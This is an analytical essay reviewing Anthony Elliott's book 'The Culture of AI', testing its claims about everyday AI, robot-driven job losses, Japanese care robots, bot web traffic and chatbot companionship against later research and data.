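# Anthony Elliott's "The Culture of AI" (2019): its claims and how they have held up

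## The book, its main claim and its reception in sociology

*The Culture of AI* (2019), by the sociologist Anthony Elliott, examines how artificial intelligence (AI) affects ordinary life, including work, travel, conversation and people's sense of who they are. Its subtitle is *Everyday Life and the Digital Revolution*, and by "digital revolution" Elliott means the combined spread of AI, robotics, automation, big data and networked devices through social life. Routledge released the paperback on 20 December 2018 under a 2019 copyright date. Elliott claims that the revolution is well under way, and that people waiting for cyborgs and super-robots are looking for it in the wrong place.

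Elliott came to the subject from social theory. He took his doctorate at Cambridge under Anthony Giddens, one of the most widely read British sociologists, and for most of his career he wrote about identity, psychoanalysis and globalisation. He wrote *Mobile Lives* (2010) with John Urry, a sociologist of travel and movement whose ideas about technical systems also appear in *The Culture of AI*. When the latter was published, Elliott was a professor at the University of South Australia and a visiting professor at Keio University in Japan; he now holds a chair at Adelaide University. His Adelaide University staff profile, *Anthony Elliott*, lists a grant of $429,401 from the Australian Research Council for work with Urry and two others on robotics and the future of work, and a seat on a national expert group on AI from 2017 to 2019.

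The book has an introduction and six chapters. "The Digital Universe" describes the technical systems behind everyday life. "The Rise of Robotics" is about work, where Elliott expects heavy job losses. "Digital Life and the Self" is about identity, and "Digital Technologies and Social Interaction" is about conversation. "Modern Societies, Mobility and Artificial Intelligence" covers self-driving cars and new forms of warfare. "AI and Social Futures" is the speculative chapter and covers intimacy, healthcare and democracy.

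Three months before publication, Elliott summarised the book's thesis in a University of South Australia (2018) press statement as "our lives are already saturated with AI". As evidence he listed technologies in everyday use, including Google Maps, Uber, Amazon recommendations, email spam filters and Siri. He argues that sociologists should study AI now, even though strong AI, meaning a machine with general, human-like intelligence, may be a long way off. In his view they don't need technical training, because they can leave the workings of machine learning to other disciplines and study its consequences, which already fall within sociology.

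He also holds that AI is neither good nor bad in itself and that its effects will depend on how people use it. In chapter 1 he calls it "double-edged", as capable of feeding an arms race as of reducing poverty and disease. Some sociologists reject this. *Robots Behaving Badly* (2026), an article in the Journal of Sociology with an anti-colonial and Indigenous approach, disputes the idea that AI is neutral and ties it to settler colonialism. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, since Elliott is talking about outcomes, which he thinks nobody can predict. Even if he is right, a system for sorting people may still reflect its builders' priorities. If it does, sociologists cannot so easily leave its workings to other disciplines, and Elliott's reassurance to his colleagues begins to look too generous.

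### From telegraph cables to invisible code

Chapter 1 opens with drones, then turns to what they run on, which Elliott calls complex digital systems. These are the linked networks, software, sensors and devices that everyday activities depend on. He treats them as social as well as technical (a card payment needs a bank, laws and a habit as well as a terminal). His description comes from complexity theory, the study of systems whose behaviour arises from many interacting parts. In his account, digital systems make daily routines fairly stable, but feedback keeps pushing the systems themselves away from equilibrium, so their course is hard to predict and can reverse. Elliott lists seven considerations that an account of these systems should address, and the first four move from the systems' size to their invisibility.

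When Elliott wrote, more than 3 billion people, almost half the world, were online. Their searches, purchases and messages relied on databases, Wi-Fi, satellite positioning and RFID, the radio tags that let a machine identify an object. Elliott argues that these systems provide repetition. A search or a bank transfer works the same way every time, so people can build their days around it. He counts robots among these systems too. The United States had 200 industrial robots in 1970, 5,500 in 1981 and 90,000 in 2001, and manufacturers sold nearly 250,000 worldwide in 2015.

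Elliott then warns against treating all of this as new. Old technologies survive inside new ones, as Urry had pointed out with the example of paper, which high-tech offices still use. Wireless networks likewise depend on wires, which Elliott traces back to the electric telegraph of the 1830s, Samuel Morse's line between Washington and Baltimore in 1843, and the cables laid under the English Channel and the Irish Sea in 1851–2. Radio, television and the communications satellites of the 1960s added further layers. Few people think about these layers when they send a message, and Elliott first introduces invisibility in this sense, as users' ignorance of the infrastructure.

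Elliott says digital networks became global between 1989 and 2007. He emphasizes 1989, when Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web, financial markets moved further into instantaneous online trading, and the GSM standard opened the way to mass mobile telephony. The first GSM call was made over a Finnish network in 1991. Soviet Communism also collapsed, which Elliott, following the sociologist Manuel Castells, attributes to Russia's failure to develop information technology. He then lists Wikipedia and iTunes in 2001, LinkedIn in 2003, Facebook in 2004, YouTube in 2005, Twitter in 2006 and smartphones in 2007.

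This history is rather loose. The Soviet Union lasted until 1991, a single cause does little to explain its collapse, and smartphones were on sale well before 2007. More interestingly, the list contains no event in AI, such as a result in machine learning or a program that learned to do something. A history of networks is a perfectly good thing to write, and Elliott covers the history of AI elsewhere in the book, but here he bases his account of how AI spread through the world on a chronology of networks.

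The fourth consideration matters most. Elliott argues that once digital systems code, sort and pass on information everywhere and more or less at once, they stop being tools and become a "surround", the background against which everything else happens. People don't see the code that opens airport doors, clears card payments and delivers text messages. He takes the idea of computing that disappears into daily activity from the writer Adam Greenfield. Elliott adds that this is a new form of invisibility, which changes the relation between what people can see, what stays hidden and who holds power.

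### Cambridge Analytica

The invisibility of a technology can give some people power over others, though it hardly does so with an automatic airport door. Elliott's example is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles to influence voters in the 2016 American presidential election. The relevant passages appear in UCD's *The Culture of AI* (2020), a friendly article from University College Dublin, which had just won funding for a visit by Elliott. He treats the scandal as normal practice in the industry. Data mining by social media companies is "the DNA of the platform economy", he writes, and companies buy and sell personal information all the time without telling the people it describes.

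When a user clicks "Like" on a page, the platform stores the click. A third party obtains it along with thousands of others, and an analyst infers from them what sort of message might move this person. The user then sees an advertisement, but never sees the profile, the inference or the reason this advertisement was chosen. The company can observe the user and act on what it knows, while the user has no similar view of the company. This process is "invisible" in a much stronger sense than doors and undersea cables are, because nobody is hiding those and anyone curious could look them up.

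Elliott also holds users partly responsible. He uses the word "sousveillance", surveillance from below, for the liking, favouriting and retweeting by which people watch one another and manage themselves. The word more often refers to citizens filming the police. People supply the data for the hidden profile in public, and often enjoy doing so.

The case is good evidence of concealment, because people did not know that their profiles were being harvested. The harvest alone cannot show whether the messages changed any votes. Elliott goes well beyond this evidence when he muses that the trend may run from the programming of computers to "the programming of people". To support that, he would need to show that the nudges work. The case also counts a little against the idea that digital power is invisible by nature, because it was front-page news in 2018.

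### Reviews, endorsements and citations

Serious criticism of the book is scarce. A reviewer writing for fellow sociologists in 2020 thought it readable, extremely valuable as a wake-up call to the discipline, and a sound place to start for anyone who knows little about AI. The same reviewer found some of Elliott's choices of thinkers and topics arbitrary. Each theme gets a handful of theorists before the chapter moves on, so students would gain more from the substance than experienced researchers, who would do better to take only the call to action. Chapter 1 fits this description, as it covers a wide range of examples and discusses each one briefly.

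Security Journal and the European Journal of Communication also reviewed the book. Abbey's, an Australian bookseller, quotes a sentence or so from each review on a page titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Both quotations praise the book as an introduction, which is consistent with the 2020 review, but a bookseller has reason to choose favourable sentences. John Ross's article in Times Higher Education is journalism about the argument, not a review. In the passage that Routledge reprints, Ross reports that Elliott thinks fear of killer robots misses the point while the prospect of mass unemployment is "very real".

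The strongest praise for *The Culture of AI* comes from five endorsements on the publisher's own page, which should be discounted because people don't write endorsements to find fault. Anthony Giddens, who was Elliott's doctoral supervisor, calls the book a "unique and original contribution" and is glad that it avoids futurology. Routledge also used his endorsement in its publicity, in the announcement *Adrift in today's sea of AI*. Judy Wajcman, who praises the book's treatment of identity, held the Anthony Giddens chair at the London School of Economics. The other three are Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council, the computer scientist Toby Walsh and the geographer Nigel Thrift. All five are serious scholars, and Walsh's agreement that AI is "already here" has some value because he works in the field.

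Citations suggest a more modest reception, respectable for a book of social theory but some way short of a landmark. Adelaide University lists 161 Scopus citations for *The Culture of AI*, against 925 for *Mobile Lives*. The older book has had nine more years to collect citations, but it also averages more per year, roughly 58 against 23.

Sociologists did take up the study of AI, as Elliott had asked. He helped by editing *The Routledge Social Science Handbook of AI*, which covers topics from employment to automated warfare. But the surge in publications came later. Solaroli and Garzonio (2026), writing in *Sociologica*, describe rapid growth in position papers, special issues and monographs between 2024 and 2026 on the implications of generative AI, which produces text and images. The timing suggests that chatbots prompted this work more than any book did.

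### Is an airport door AI?

Airport doors open by way of the digital surround in chapter 1, but by AI in the 2018 press statement. Elliott used the example again in a 2024 interview about a later book, published in the *Recently Published Book Spotlight* on the American Philosophical Association's blog. The change from "digital system" to "AI" matters because a motion sensor and a relay can open a door without any code. If automatic doors count as AI, then AI was already everywhere in big airports decades ago, and its presence there was not news in 2018. Thrift's endorsement describes the book's subject fairly accurately, and without intending criticism, as a "grab-bag of software".

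The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the problem is the term "artificial intelligence" itself, which has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. When the computer scientist John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed the field's founding workshop of 1956, they listed programming languages, computational complexity, neural networks and self-improving machines together. They only conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, so they did not have to define intelligence. If Bender is right, "AI is everywhere" has a more serious problem than being too easy to satisfy, because no evidence could count for or against a claim with no fixed meaning.

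Elliott can defend his broad use of "AI" by pointing to textbooks that define it just as broadly. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Defining "Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's influential textbook, which defines AI in terms of intelligent agents that receive percepts from their environment and act on it. Another textbook, in its section *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, counts thermostats, worms, dogs and countries as agents and treats intelligence as a matter of degree. An agent is more intelligent the better its actions suit its circumstances and goals, and the more it takes their consequences into account. An automatic door is plainly an agent in this sense too. These definitions support Elliott's usage, but not really his claim. If intelligence is a matter of degree, we need to know how much of it has entered daily life and since when, and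 a list that runs from doors to Alexa without grading them can't show that.

Elliott himself offers a better reply in the same press statement, where he says that advanced AI differs from earlier automation because it is increasingly mobile, aware of its situation, adaptive and in communication with other intelligent machines. The door doesn't qualify, because it senses people but never adapts. A spam filter that learns from the messages users mark as junk is at least adaptive, and a navigation app that reroutes drivers using live traffic data has roughly all four properties. This leaves a smaller claim, that by 2018 adaptive software had become part of shopping, driving, correspondence and customer service, mostly without anyone remarking on it. That claim is true, would have been false in 1990, and gives sociologists enough to work with.

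### The present against the future

*The Culture of AI* came out almost four years before ChatGPT. Most of the software on Elliott's list did one job: it recommended a book, filtered a message or found a route. Models that write, program and answer questions on nearly any subject are a different sort of thing, and a reader who had learned from Elliott to stop worrying about future machines had little to think about them with. His favourite comparison shows the strain. AI is like electricity, he said in 2018 and again in 2024, because it is everywhere and nobody notices it. People who put a question to a chatbot generally do notice. They went there to talk to it. (What they cannot see is how the company trained the model and what it steers the model towards, so the Cambridge Analytica kind of invisibility carries over better than the airport-door kind.)

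By 2026 sociology journals had taken up the subject that Elliott set aside, AI as a threat to humanity. *A sociology without humans* (2026), in Current Sociology, discusses this threat, citing as one reason the massive investment now going into systems with increasing agency. Definitions of AI in reference works have also broadened. The anthropologist Jennifer Cearns's encyclopedia entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still lists Siri and Alexa first among applications, as Elliott might have, but its definition now includes the generation of text, images, music and code.

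Elliott's best defence here is that expectations are part of the present. Companies spend money, governments write laws and students choose careers because of machines that do not exist yet, and all of that is everyday life in his sense. He also soon widened his view. *Making Sense of AI* (2022), published before ChatGPT appeared, ends with a chapter on the futures of AI. Dariusz Brzeziński explains in *Book Review* (2023) that Elliott describes two camps there, transformationalists, who think AI is remaking the economy and society, and sceptics, who think the change is exaggerated. Elliott finds both too simple. The last chapter even considers the "technological singularity", the idea that machine intelligence might run beyond human control or understanding. Brzeziński admires the balance. The drawback is that Elliott takes a position between two forecasts without making one of his own,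 so later evidence can hardly prove him wrong.

*Algorithms of Anxiety* (2024) goes further and makes the future a subject in its own right by focusing on fear. In the interview for the Blog of the APA, Elliott lists many digital fears, including information overload, deepfakes, ChatGPT and artificial general intelligence that surpasses human intelligence. His list ends with "the mother of all AI fears", that AI will destroy humanity. In a 2025 review in *Book Review*, the digital humanities scholar James Smithies also reads the whole book as an account of modern life under algorithms, overshadowed by the existential fear of general AI. Elliott dismissed super-robots in 2019, but now he discusses them as something people dread. This is a real improvement, and it suits a sociologist trained in psychoanalysis. A theory of fear can explain why people dread such machines, but the argument over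 superintelligence is about whether they have good reason to. That depends on the machines, and Elliott's approach gives him no way to assess it.

His research has since moved a little closer to that question. In September 2026 he held a residency at the Paris Institute for Advanced Study to write about the consequences of outsourcing decisions to smart machines, a topic that is hard to discuss without considering what the machines can do.

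Smithies objects to gloom about algorithms. He suspects that critics mistake algorithms for the whole of digital technology, forget the networks, servers, chips and interfaces around them, and end up feeling powerless before something that people designed and can regulate. His target is the 2024 book. The criticism applies much less to *The Culture of AI*, whose first chapter, though imprecise about dates, is almost entirely about cables, standards and satellites, and the people who built them.

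## Robots and jobs, in the United States and Japan

Elliott's forecast of heavy job losses is the most testable part of *The Culture of AI*, because he attaches numbers to it. *Robotics and jobs*, an edited extract from the book in The Adelaide Review, presents the forecast as part of a debate between transformationalists and sceptics, which Elliott returned to in *Making Sense of AI*. The sceptics point out that robots cannot yet reprogram or service themselves, so automation creates skilled jobs for technicians and programmers. Elliott finds the evidence for this "increasingly brittle". He relies on the futurist Martin Ford, who argues that the American economy has become steadily worse at creating jobs because technology pushes people out of the workforce. Elliott accepts that automation won't eliminate all jobs, but his position is much closer to the transformationalists'.

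Elliott expects skilled workers to lose jobs as well as low-paid ones, so he calls robotics "largely collar blind". His examples include a robot that lays 3,000 bricks a day, against an average worker's 500, and the online legal service LegalZoom. He also expects inequality to widen, with many workers unemployed while many highly skilled professionals grow richer. These two expectations conflict slightly, because professionals should also lose out if robots replace workers regardless of skill. Both can be true only if automation benefits some skilled workers and harms others, and Elliott doesn't explain which workers will fall into each group.

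For long-term trends, Elliott cites the economist Jeffrey Sachs. Farm workers made up 36% of the American labour force in 1900 and less than 1% in 2015, while the share in mining, construction and manufacturing fell from 24% to 14%. Sachs argues that productivity has grown faster than wages, that labour's share of national income has fallen, and that robots and smart machines are one main reason. The farm figures are odd evidence for a jobless future, though, because machines took over nearly all of that work and Americans found other jobs, as a sceptic would have predicted.

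### Two forecasts of job losses

Elliott cites a 2017 World Economic Forum report as forecasting a net loss of over 5 million jobs in 15 developed countries by 2020. The Forum published the forecast in January 2016, not 2017. "Developed" is also wrong, because the Forum's press release, *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), lists China, India, Brazil and the whole of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations among the 15 economies.

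How the Forum arrived at the number matters more than these small slips. For *The Future of Jobs* (2016), it asked personnel chiefs and other senior executives at 371 large employers how they expected jobs in their industries to change. It combined their answers with employment data and forecast 7.1 million jobs lost and 2 million gained. The Forum did forecast losses, but the forecast was hardly about robots. When the executives named the top trends driving change, 44% chose flexible work and the changing nature of work, 9% chose robotics and autonomous transport, and 7% chose AI.

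The forecast net loss was also small. The 15 economies held 65% of the world's workforce, roughly 2 billion people, so the loss comes to about a quarter of one per cent. Nobody can test the forecast properly, because by 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic had put far more people out of work for reasons unrelated to machines. The executives expected about 4.8 million of the losses to fall in office and administrative work and only 1.6 million in manufacturing, which supports Elliott's "collar blind" claim better than the example of a bricklaying robot does.

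His figure for Southeast Asia is far larger, and he misstates it more seriously. He writes that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, predicts that robots are likely to replace over 137 million workers in the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Indonesia and Cambodia "in the near future". The ILO put about 56% of salaried employment in those countries at high risk over the next couple of decades and added that mass displacement was not imminent, as UN News reported in *As robotics advance in South-East Asia, investment needed to build skilled workforce* (2016). Its estimate covers the jobs that machines might be able to do, but not whether employers will buy the machines or where the workers will go if they do.

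Elliott puts the two figures in consecutive sentences, yet the Forum's executives expected Southeast Asia (ASEAN) to gain 3.72 jobs for every job lost, the best ratio of any of the 15 economies. Both sources could be right, since one covered the next five years and the other about the next twenty.

About half of the couple of decades the ILO gave has passed. In a 2026 brief, covered in Bernama's *AI May Affect Nearly 80 Million Workers In The ASEAN Region*, the ILO found that employment in the occupations most exposed to generative AI was still growing across ASEAN and that widespread disruption was "not yet visible". Adoption there is at an early stage, so these findings are weak evidence that jobs will be safe over the next ten years.

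Phu Huynh, who co-wrote the ILO's 2016 work on automation, has since estimated with Felix Weidenkaff that generative AI could affect between 21% and 28% of jobs in selected ASEAN countries, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Philippines among ASEAN countries most affected by AI at work, report finds*. They see a greater risk of outright replacement for only 3% to 4% of jobs in the Philippines, Indonesia and Thailand. Clerks are the exception, with 67.5% of clerical support workers in Indonesia in the highest exposure group, as eTrade for all reports. The 3% can't fairly be compared with the old 56%, because the newer figure covers only generative AI. But Huynh and Weidenkaff distinguish between exposure and replacement, which Elliott conflated.

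### Retraining

About 65% of the executives in the Forum's survey planned to invest in retraining their current employees, more than chose any other strategy. Elliott calls faith in retraining "the illusion of new individualism". New individualism is his term for a culture that expects people to keep reinventing themselves, and its ideal worker is "endlessly pliable" and always up to date in digital skills. He considers this ideal distinctively Western. He also thinks it describes few real lives, because automation has left many ordinary workers with less skilled work and no better access to education.

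The Forum, one of the keenest advocates of retraining, came close to agreeing with Elliott. It warned of a vicious cycle in which low-skilled office and factory workers may face redundancy unless they retrain, while rapid change gives their employers less reason to pay for it. An employer who expects a skill to be useful for three years has little to gain from spending one of them teaching it. But this argument is about who pays, and is not evidence that retraining fails when a government covers the cost. Elliott would need results from actual programmes to call the whole idea an illusion.

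### Six jobs per robot

Elliott writes that every new robot in the workplace "leads to at least six job losses". This is his most striking number and the one with the best research behind it. It apparently comes from a 2017 working paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), reports 5.6 fewer workers for each new robot in a local labour market. Elliott rounds this up to six and presents an average as a minimum.

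The economists studied how industrial robots affected American employment between 1990 and 2007. They divided the country into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people both live and work. To score each zone's exposure to robots, they measured how quickly robots had spread through 19 industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States, and weighted each industry by its share of the zone's jobs before the robots came. A zone with many car plants therefore got a high score. Using European figures helped filter out purely American reasons for buying robots, such as bad labour relations in one industry. The economists then checked whether employment and wages had done worse in the more exposed zones.

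The published version of *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that one extra robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a commuting zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%. The United States had added about 120,000 robots, and the local estimates imply 756,000 fewer jobs, or roughly six per robot.

This result comes from comparing places with one another, so it cannot simply be added up into a national total. Suppose a car plant in Michigan buys robots and dismisses its welders. The welders spend less, so local shops and builders cut staff too. In the economists' model, businesses that serve local customers account for about two-thirds of the fall in demand for labour. Meanwhile, car buyers in Texas pay less and have money left for other things, and shareholders across the country earn more. Those gains create jobs far from Michigan.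 Comparing Michigan with Texas doesn't reveal these gains, and it makes Michigan's losses look bigger because they are measured against a state that has gained jobs.

To get a national figure, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to model trade between the zones. They assumed, among other things, that a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30%, and arrived at 3.3 jobs lost per robot, or about 400,000 in all. With data up to 2014, the local estimate falls to about four jobs per robot and the national one, on their figures, to about 2.3. They urge more caution about the national estimates, which depend on the model. The local figure hardly changed between 2017 and 2020, but the national estimate of 3.3 is the better starting point for judging the effect of robots on American employment as a whole.

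Multiplying six lost jobs per robot by the world's five million robots makes even less sense. The result, 30 million jobs, is meaningless because the estimate comes from one country at a time when it had few robots. A country that exports cars may gain jobs from robots at the expense of rival car makers abroad, and a country short of workers may have no workers for robots to displace. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that employment may respond differently once robots become widespread. Their definition of a robot covers machines that weld, paint and assemble, but excludes AI, and they found most of the job losses in routine manual occupations. The strongest research in Elliott's argument is therefore no evidence for his claims about "intelligent algorithms" and skilled work.

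### Counting the robots

Elliott's figures for robots have held up much better than his figures for jobs. He gives sales of nearly 250,000 robots in 2015 and a growth rate of about 10% a year, which would bring sales to about 650,000 in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry body that keeps the count, reports more than 600,000 installations in 2025, so actual growth was about 9% a year.

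The Federation also counts 5 million robots in operation. That is a running total, and the projected annual sales from 2016 to 2025 add up to about 4.4 million. Factories were already running older robots in 2015 and have scrapped some since, so 5 million is about what one would expect from Elliott's growth rate.

The robots came more or less on schedule, but relatively few of them went to the United States. American firms installed 38,000 in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), and more than a third of those went to the car industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo had worked through an aggressive scenario for 2015 to 2025 in which the country added 5.25 robots per thousand workers and the share of the population in work fell by a full percentage point. By their conversion, that means about 63,000 extra robots a year.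 The 38,000 is well short of this, even before subtracting the machines that replaced old ones. At 3.3 jobs each, 38,000 robots would eliminate about 125,000 jobs, less than a tenth of one per cent of American employment. The number of jobs lost per robot may have changed since 2007, but it would have to be enormously higher for industrial robots to cause mass unemployment. If jobs disappear on the scale that Elliott feared, software will have to be the main cause.

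### Where workers are scarce

Fleming (2018), in *Robots and Organization Studies*, makes a better sceptical argument than the one about robot technicians. He argues that whether an employer uses a machine seldom depends only on whether it can do the job. It also depends on the price of labour, the nature of the task and the balance of power inside the organisation. He calls this "bounded automation". Machines do most of the sewer cleaning in London, but in Delhi a man named Devi Lal dived into the sewage in his underwear for £3.50 a day, because he cost less than the machine. Fleming expects badly paid jobs to multiply, so he shares Elliott's worry about inequality but rejects the prediction of a jobless future.

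His argument works best for expensive machinery. A firm that can rent software for a fraction of a clerk's salary has much less reason to keep the clerk. Fleming's own paper includes such a case, the Japanese insurer Fukoku Mutual Life, which made 34 employees redundant in 2016 and gave their work to IBM's Watson software.

If cheap labour holds automation back, scarce labour ought to speed it up, and Japan is the obvious place to look. In chapter 1, Elliott lists Japan with Germany, Korea and the United States as countries where demand has especially driven the growth of robotics. After the book, he researched elderly care in Japan with support from the Toyota Foundation and presented the work in a talk, the University of Tokyo's *Social Science after the Digital Revolution* (2023). Japan still has the second-largest stock of industrial robots in the world. China has around 2 million, about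 4.5 times as many, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

Kushida (2024), in *Japan's Aging Society as a Technological Opportunity*, explains how a shortage of workers changes the effects of automation. The average Japanese taxi driver was 60 in 2019 and the average full-time farmer 69.5 in 2021, and the country has been unwilling to admit immigrants in large numbers. A driverless minibus would replace a paid driver where drivers are plentiful, but rural Japan is losing bus routes because it lacks drivers, so there the minibus would keep a village connected without displacing anyone. Other machines, such as some construction equipment, let relatively unskilled workers do tasks that used to take years to learn.

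Kushida supports this argument about incentives with cases from particular industries, but doesn't measure what robots have done to Japanese employment overall. The Fukoku redundancies show that a country can have too few drivers and too many clerks at the same time. Kushida also describes how large Japanese companies, which have long avoided mass dismissals, shrink by retiring older staff early and hiring fewer new people. If they cut jobs this way when they automate, the losers will be young people who are never offered a job, and layoff counts won't include them.

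Elderly care ought to be the easiest case for robots, since Japan needs more carers than it can find. In an interview with Danely in *Relatives and Robots*, the anthropologist James Wright describes what happened when a care home tried three robots: Hug, a lifting machine; Paro, a robotic seal; and Pepper, a talking humanoid. He spent seven months in the home, after three months with the engineers who ran a large government project on care robots. Over 80% of the home's care workers reported back pain, so everyone expected them to welcome Hug, but they rejected it, perhaps more firmly than either of the other robots. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that the machine moved residents "like a piece of luggage".

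The robots also created work for staff, who had to clean, store, update and move them in time they would otherwise have spent with residents. Wright calls this a kind of deskilling, because talking to an old person and earning their trust takes more skill than moving a robot around. This is one home, and its robots were early models. The case fits Elliott's remark about deskilling rather well but his forecast of displacement badly, since nobody lost their job to the robots, which were eventually removed. Cost is another obstacle. Naonori Kodate, reviewing the anthropologist Shawn Bender's book *Feeling Machines* (2025), notes that most facilities cannot really afford high-tech care robots such as Paro.

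The care workers were not hostile to technology in general, either. They already kept their records on iPads, and the home later bought robotic vacuum cleaners, which did a job none of them wanted.

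## Chatbots, companions and the changing self

Elliott thinks AI changes people as well as their jobs. In *The Culture of AI* he argues that digital life is "profoundly changing relations" between public and political life and private, sexual and psychological life. Much of his evidence comes from social media. He cites research on social disconnection, anxiety about intimacy and "the cult of digital exhibitionism", along with studies suggesting that selfie culture "oversimplifies the self" and is connected to narcissism, addiction, mental illness and even suicide. That connection is weak evidence of harm, since unhappy people may simply post more.

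The point about simplification is better. Most people behave differently with a sister than with a boss, but a profile shows both the same version of them, usually a flattering one. Users learn from likes which pictures were popular and post more of the same. Elliott describes people on these platforms as "caught up in a wider process of self-regulation and self-mobilising".

The book draws partly on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared everyday life to theatre, where people perform for others front stage and drop the act backstage. Diggit Magazine's *Digital facework and the digital interaction order* quotes his definition of interaction, which requires people to be "physically in one another's presence". He considered telephone calls and letters reduced versions of face-to-face interaction. In Goffman's terms, a selfie taken in the bedroom shows others part of the backstage, which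 is roughly what Elliott means by a changed relation between public and private.

By Goffman's definition, a chat with a bot isn't even a reduced interaction, as a phone call is, because there is no person at the other end. Yet the chat has questions, jokes and apologies, and people take turns with the bot much as they would with a friend. In his 2018 statement to the University of South Australia, Elliott said that AI was blurring the line around human conversation, and he mentioned online customer care "that you thought was handled by a real person". In that example, the customer mistakes software for a person. It does little to explain why people confide in something they know to be software, which is stranger than being fooled.

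### Sixty per cent of internet traffic

In the same statement Elliott said that machine-to-machine communication now generated more than 60% of internet traffic, and described it as "conversation generated by chatbots and softbots". (A softbot is a program that carries out tasks online.) He named no source. The figure probably goes back to Imperva's *Bot traffic is up to 61.5% of all website traffic* (2013), a web security report that covered 1.45 billion visits to 20,000 sites over 90 days and classed 61.5% of the visitors as bots. A 2014 NPR story, WNYC's *In A Battle For Web Traffic, Bad Bots Are Going After Grandma*, described them as "bots talking to other bots", which is close to Elliott's wording. If this is where he got it, the number was almost five years old. It also covered only visits to websites, a much narrower category than internet traffic, which includes streamed films and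 video calls.

Hardly any of those bots were holding conversations. Silicon UK's *Bots Make Up Majority Of Website Traffic* divides the full 61.5% into five categories: search engines and other legitimate bots (31%), impersonators (20.5%), scrapers that copy data (5%), hacking tools (4.5%) and spammers (0.5%). None of these categories is for chatbots. When a search engine's crawler requests a page from a server and copies it for an index, an engineer might call the exchange communication, but it isn't conversation.

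Bots' share of web traffic had apparently dropped by the time Elliott used the figure. Imperva's *2025 Bad Bot Report* (2025) puts it at 51% in 2024, the first time in a decade that bots had overtaken humans, which implies that their share was below half in 2018. The next edition, *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), gives 53% for 2025.

Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, counts requests for web pages instead. In June 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had passed humans "for the first time in the Internet's history". Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026) put the bots' share at 57.2%. Imperva had already counted more bot traffic than human traffic, and Cloudflare may have too, since its own review of 2025, as reported in PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*, put humans at only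 43.5% of page requests. These percentages depend heavily on who is counting and how, so differences of a few points mean little.

AI explains part of the recent growth, but even AI bots mostly don't chat. In the 2025 figures, AI bots other than Google's crawler made 4.2% of page requests, while bots unrelated to AI made 47.9%. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) lists three purposes for AI crawling: collecting text to train models, finding pages for a chatbot's search function, and carrying out a task for a user. Training is the biggest. In IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026), the engineer Sandi Besen points out that one question to a research agent can set off something like 20 searches, which the statistics then count as 20 machine requests. An evening spent confiding in a chatbot in an app may involve almost no page requests, so the count misses the conversations that Elliott was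 worried about.

Counting words would be more relevant. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted that ChatGPT will at some point "say more words a day than all humans say", according to Axios' *The web's bot-versus-bot future* (2025). This is only a forecast, and Altman sells the product. Elliott's statistic was wrong, but he had a fairly good sense of where conversation was going.

### Companions without bodies

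Elliott was more careful with other people's forecasts. The British author David Levy predicted that marriages between humans and robots would be commonplace by 2050. Elliott discusses a Californian company that builds sex robots, but he calls Levy's prediction "unlikely". With 24 years left, the machines that large numbers of people have grown attached to so far are text and voices on a phone, not physical robots.

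ChatGPT had 1 billion monthly app users by June 2026, according to Hello Partner, but most of what people ask a general assistant has nothing to do with companionship. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) is more relevant. It surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 about AI companions, meaning digital friends or characters designed for personal conversation. Of these teenagers, 72% had tried one and 52% used them at least a few times a month. About a third had used them for social interaction or relationships, and about a third of users had taken a serious matter to a companion instead of a person. Yet 80% of users spent more time with their real friends than with companions. A one-time survey can't show whether the companions made anyone lonelier, but this one shows that talking to software for company had become ordinary among American teenagers within seven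 years of Elliott's book.

Experiments on loneliness have had mixed results. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that a conversation with a companion relieved loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. They measured this relief soon after the chat, so the finding doesn't show that companions do more than ease loneliness temporarily.

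*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, covered a longer period. The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks under one of nine conditions. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more engaging one, and they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They sent more than 300,000 messages in total. The assigned condition mattered less than how much people chose to use ChatGPT. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and they socialised less.

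The researchers randomised the type of chatbot, but each participant decided how long to spend with it. Lonely people may just have talked more, so this result does not prove that chatbots isolate people. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it did not test whether four weeks of ChatGPT is better or worse than four weeks without it.

These findings seem to partly support Elliott, who said in a 2024 interview with the Blog of the APA that AI creates "new subjects", people who turn to chatbots and other technologies to escape the "emotional torments of interpersonal relationships". The heavy users in the trial look a bit like that, and so do the teenagers who take serious matters to a companion. But most of the teenagers seem to use the software without giving up their friends. The interviews in Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* also complicate the idea of escape. One chatbot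 user there, who had lived abroad, blamed American conditions and said, "I feel like I'm spending a lot of my time by myself." This person seems to have lacked relationships rather than fled demanding ones.

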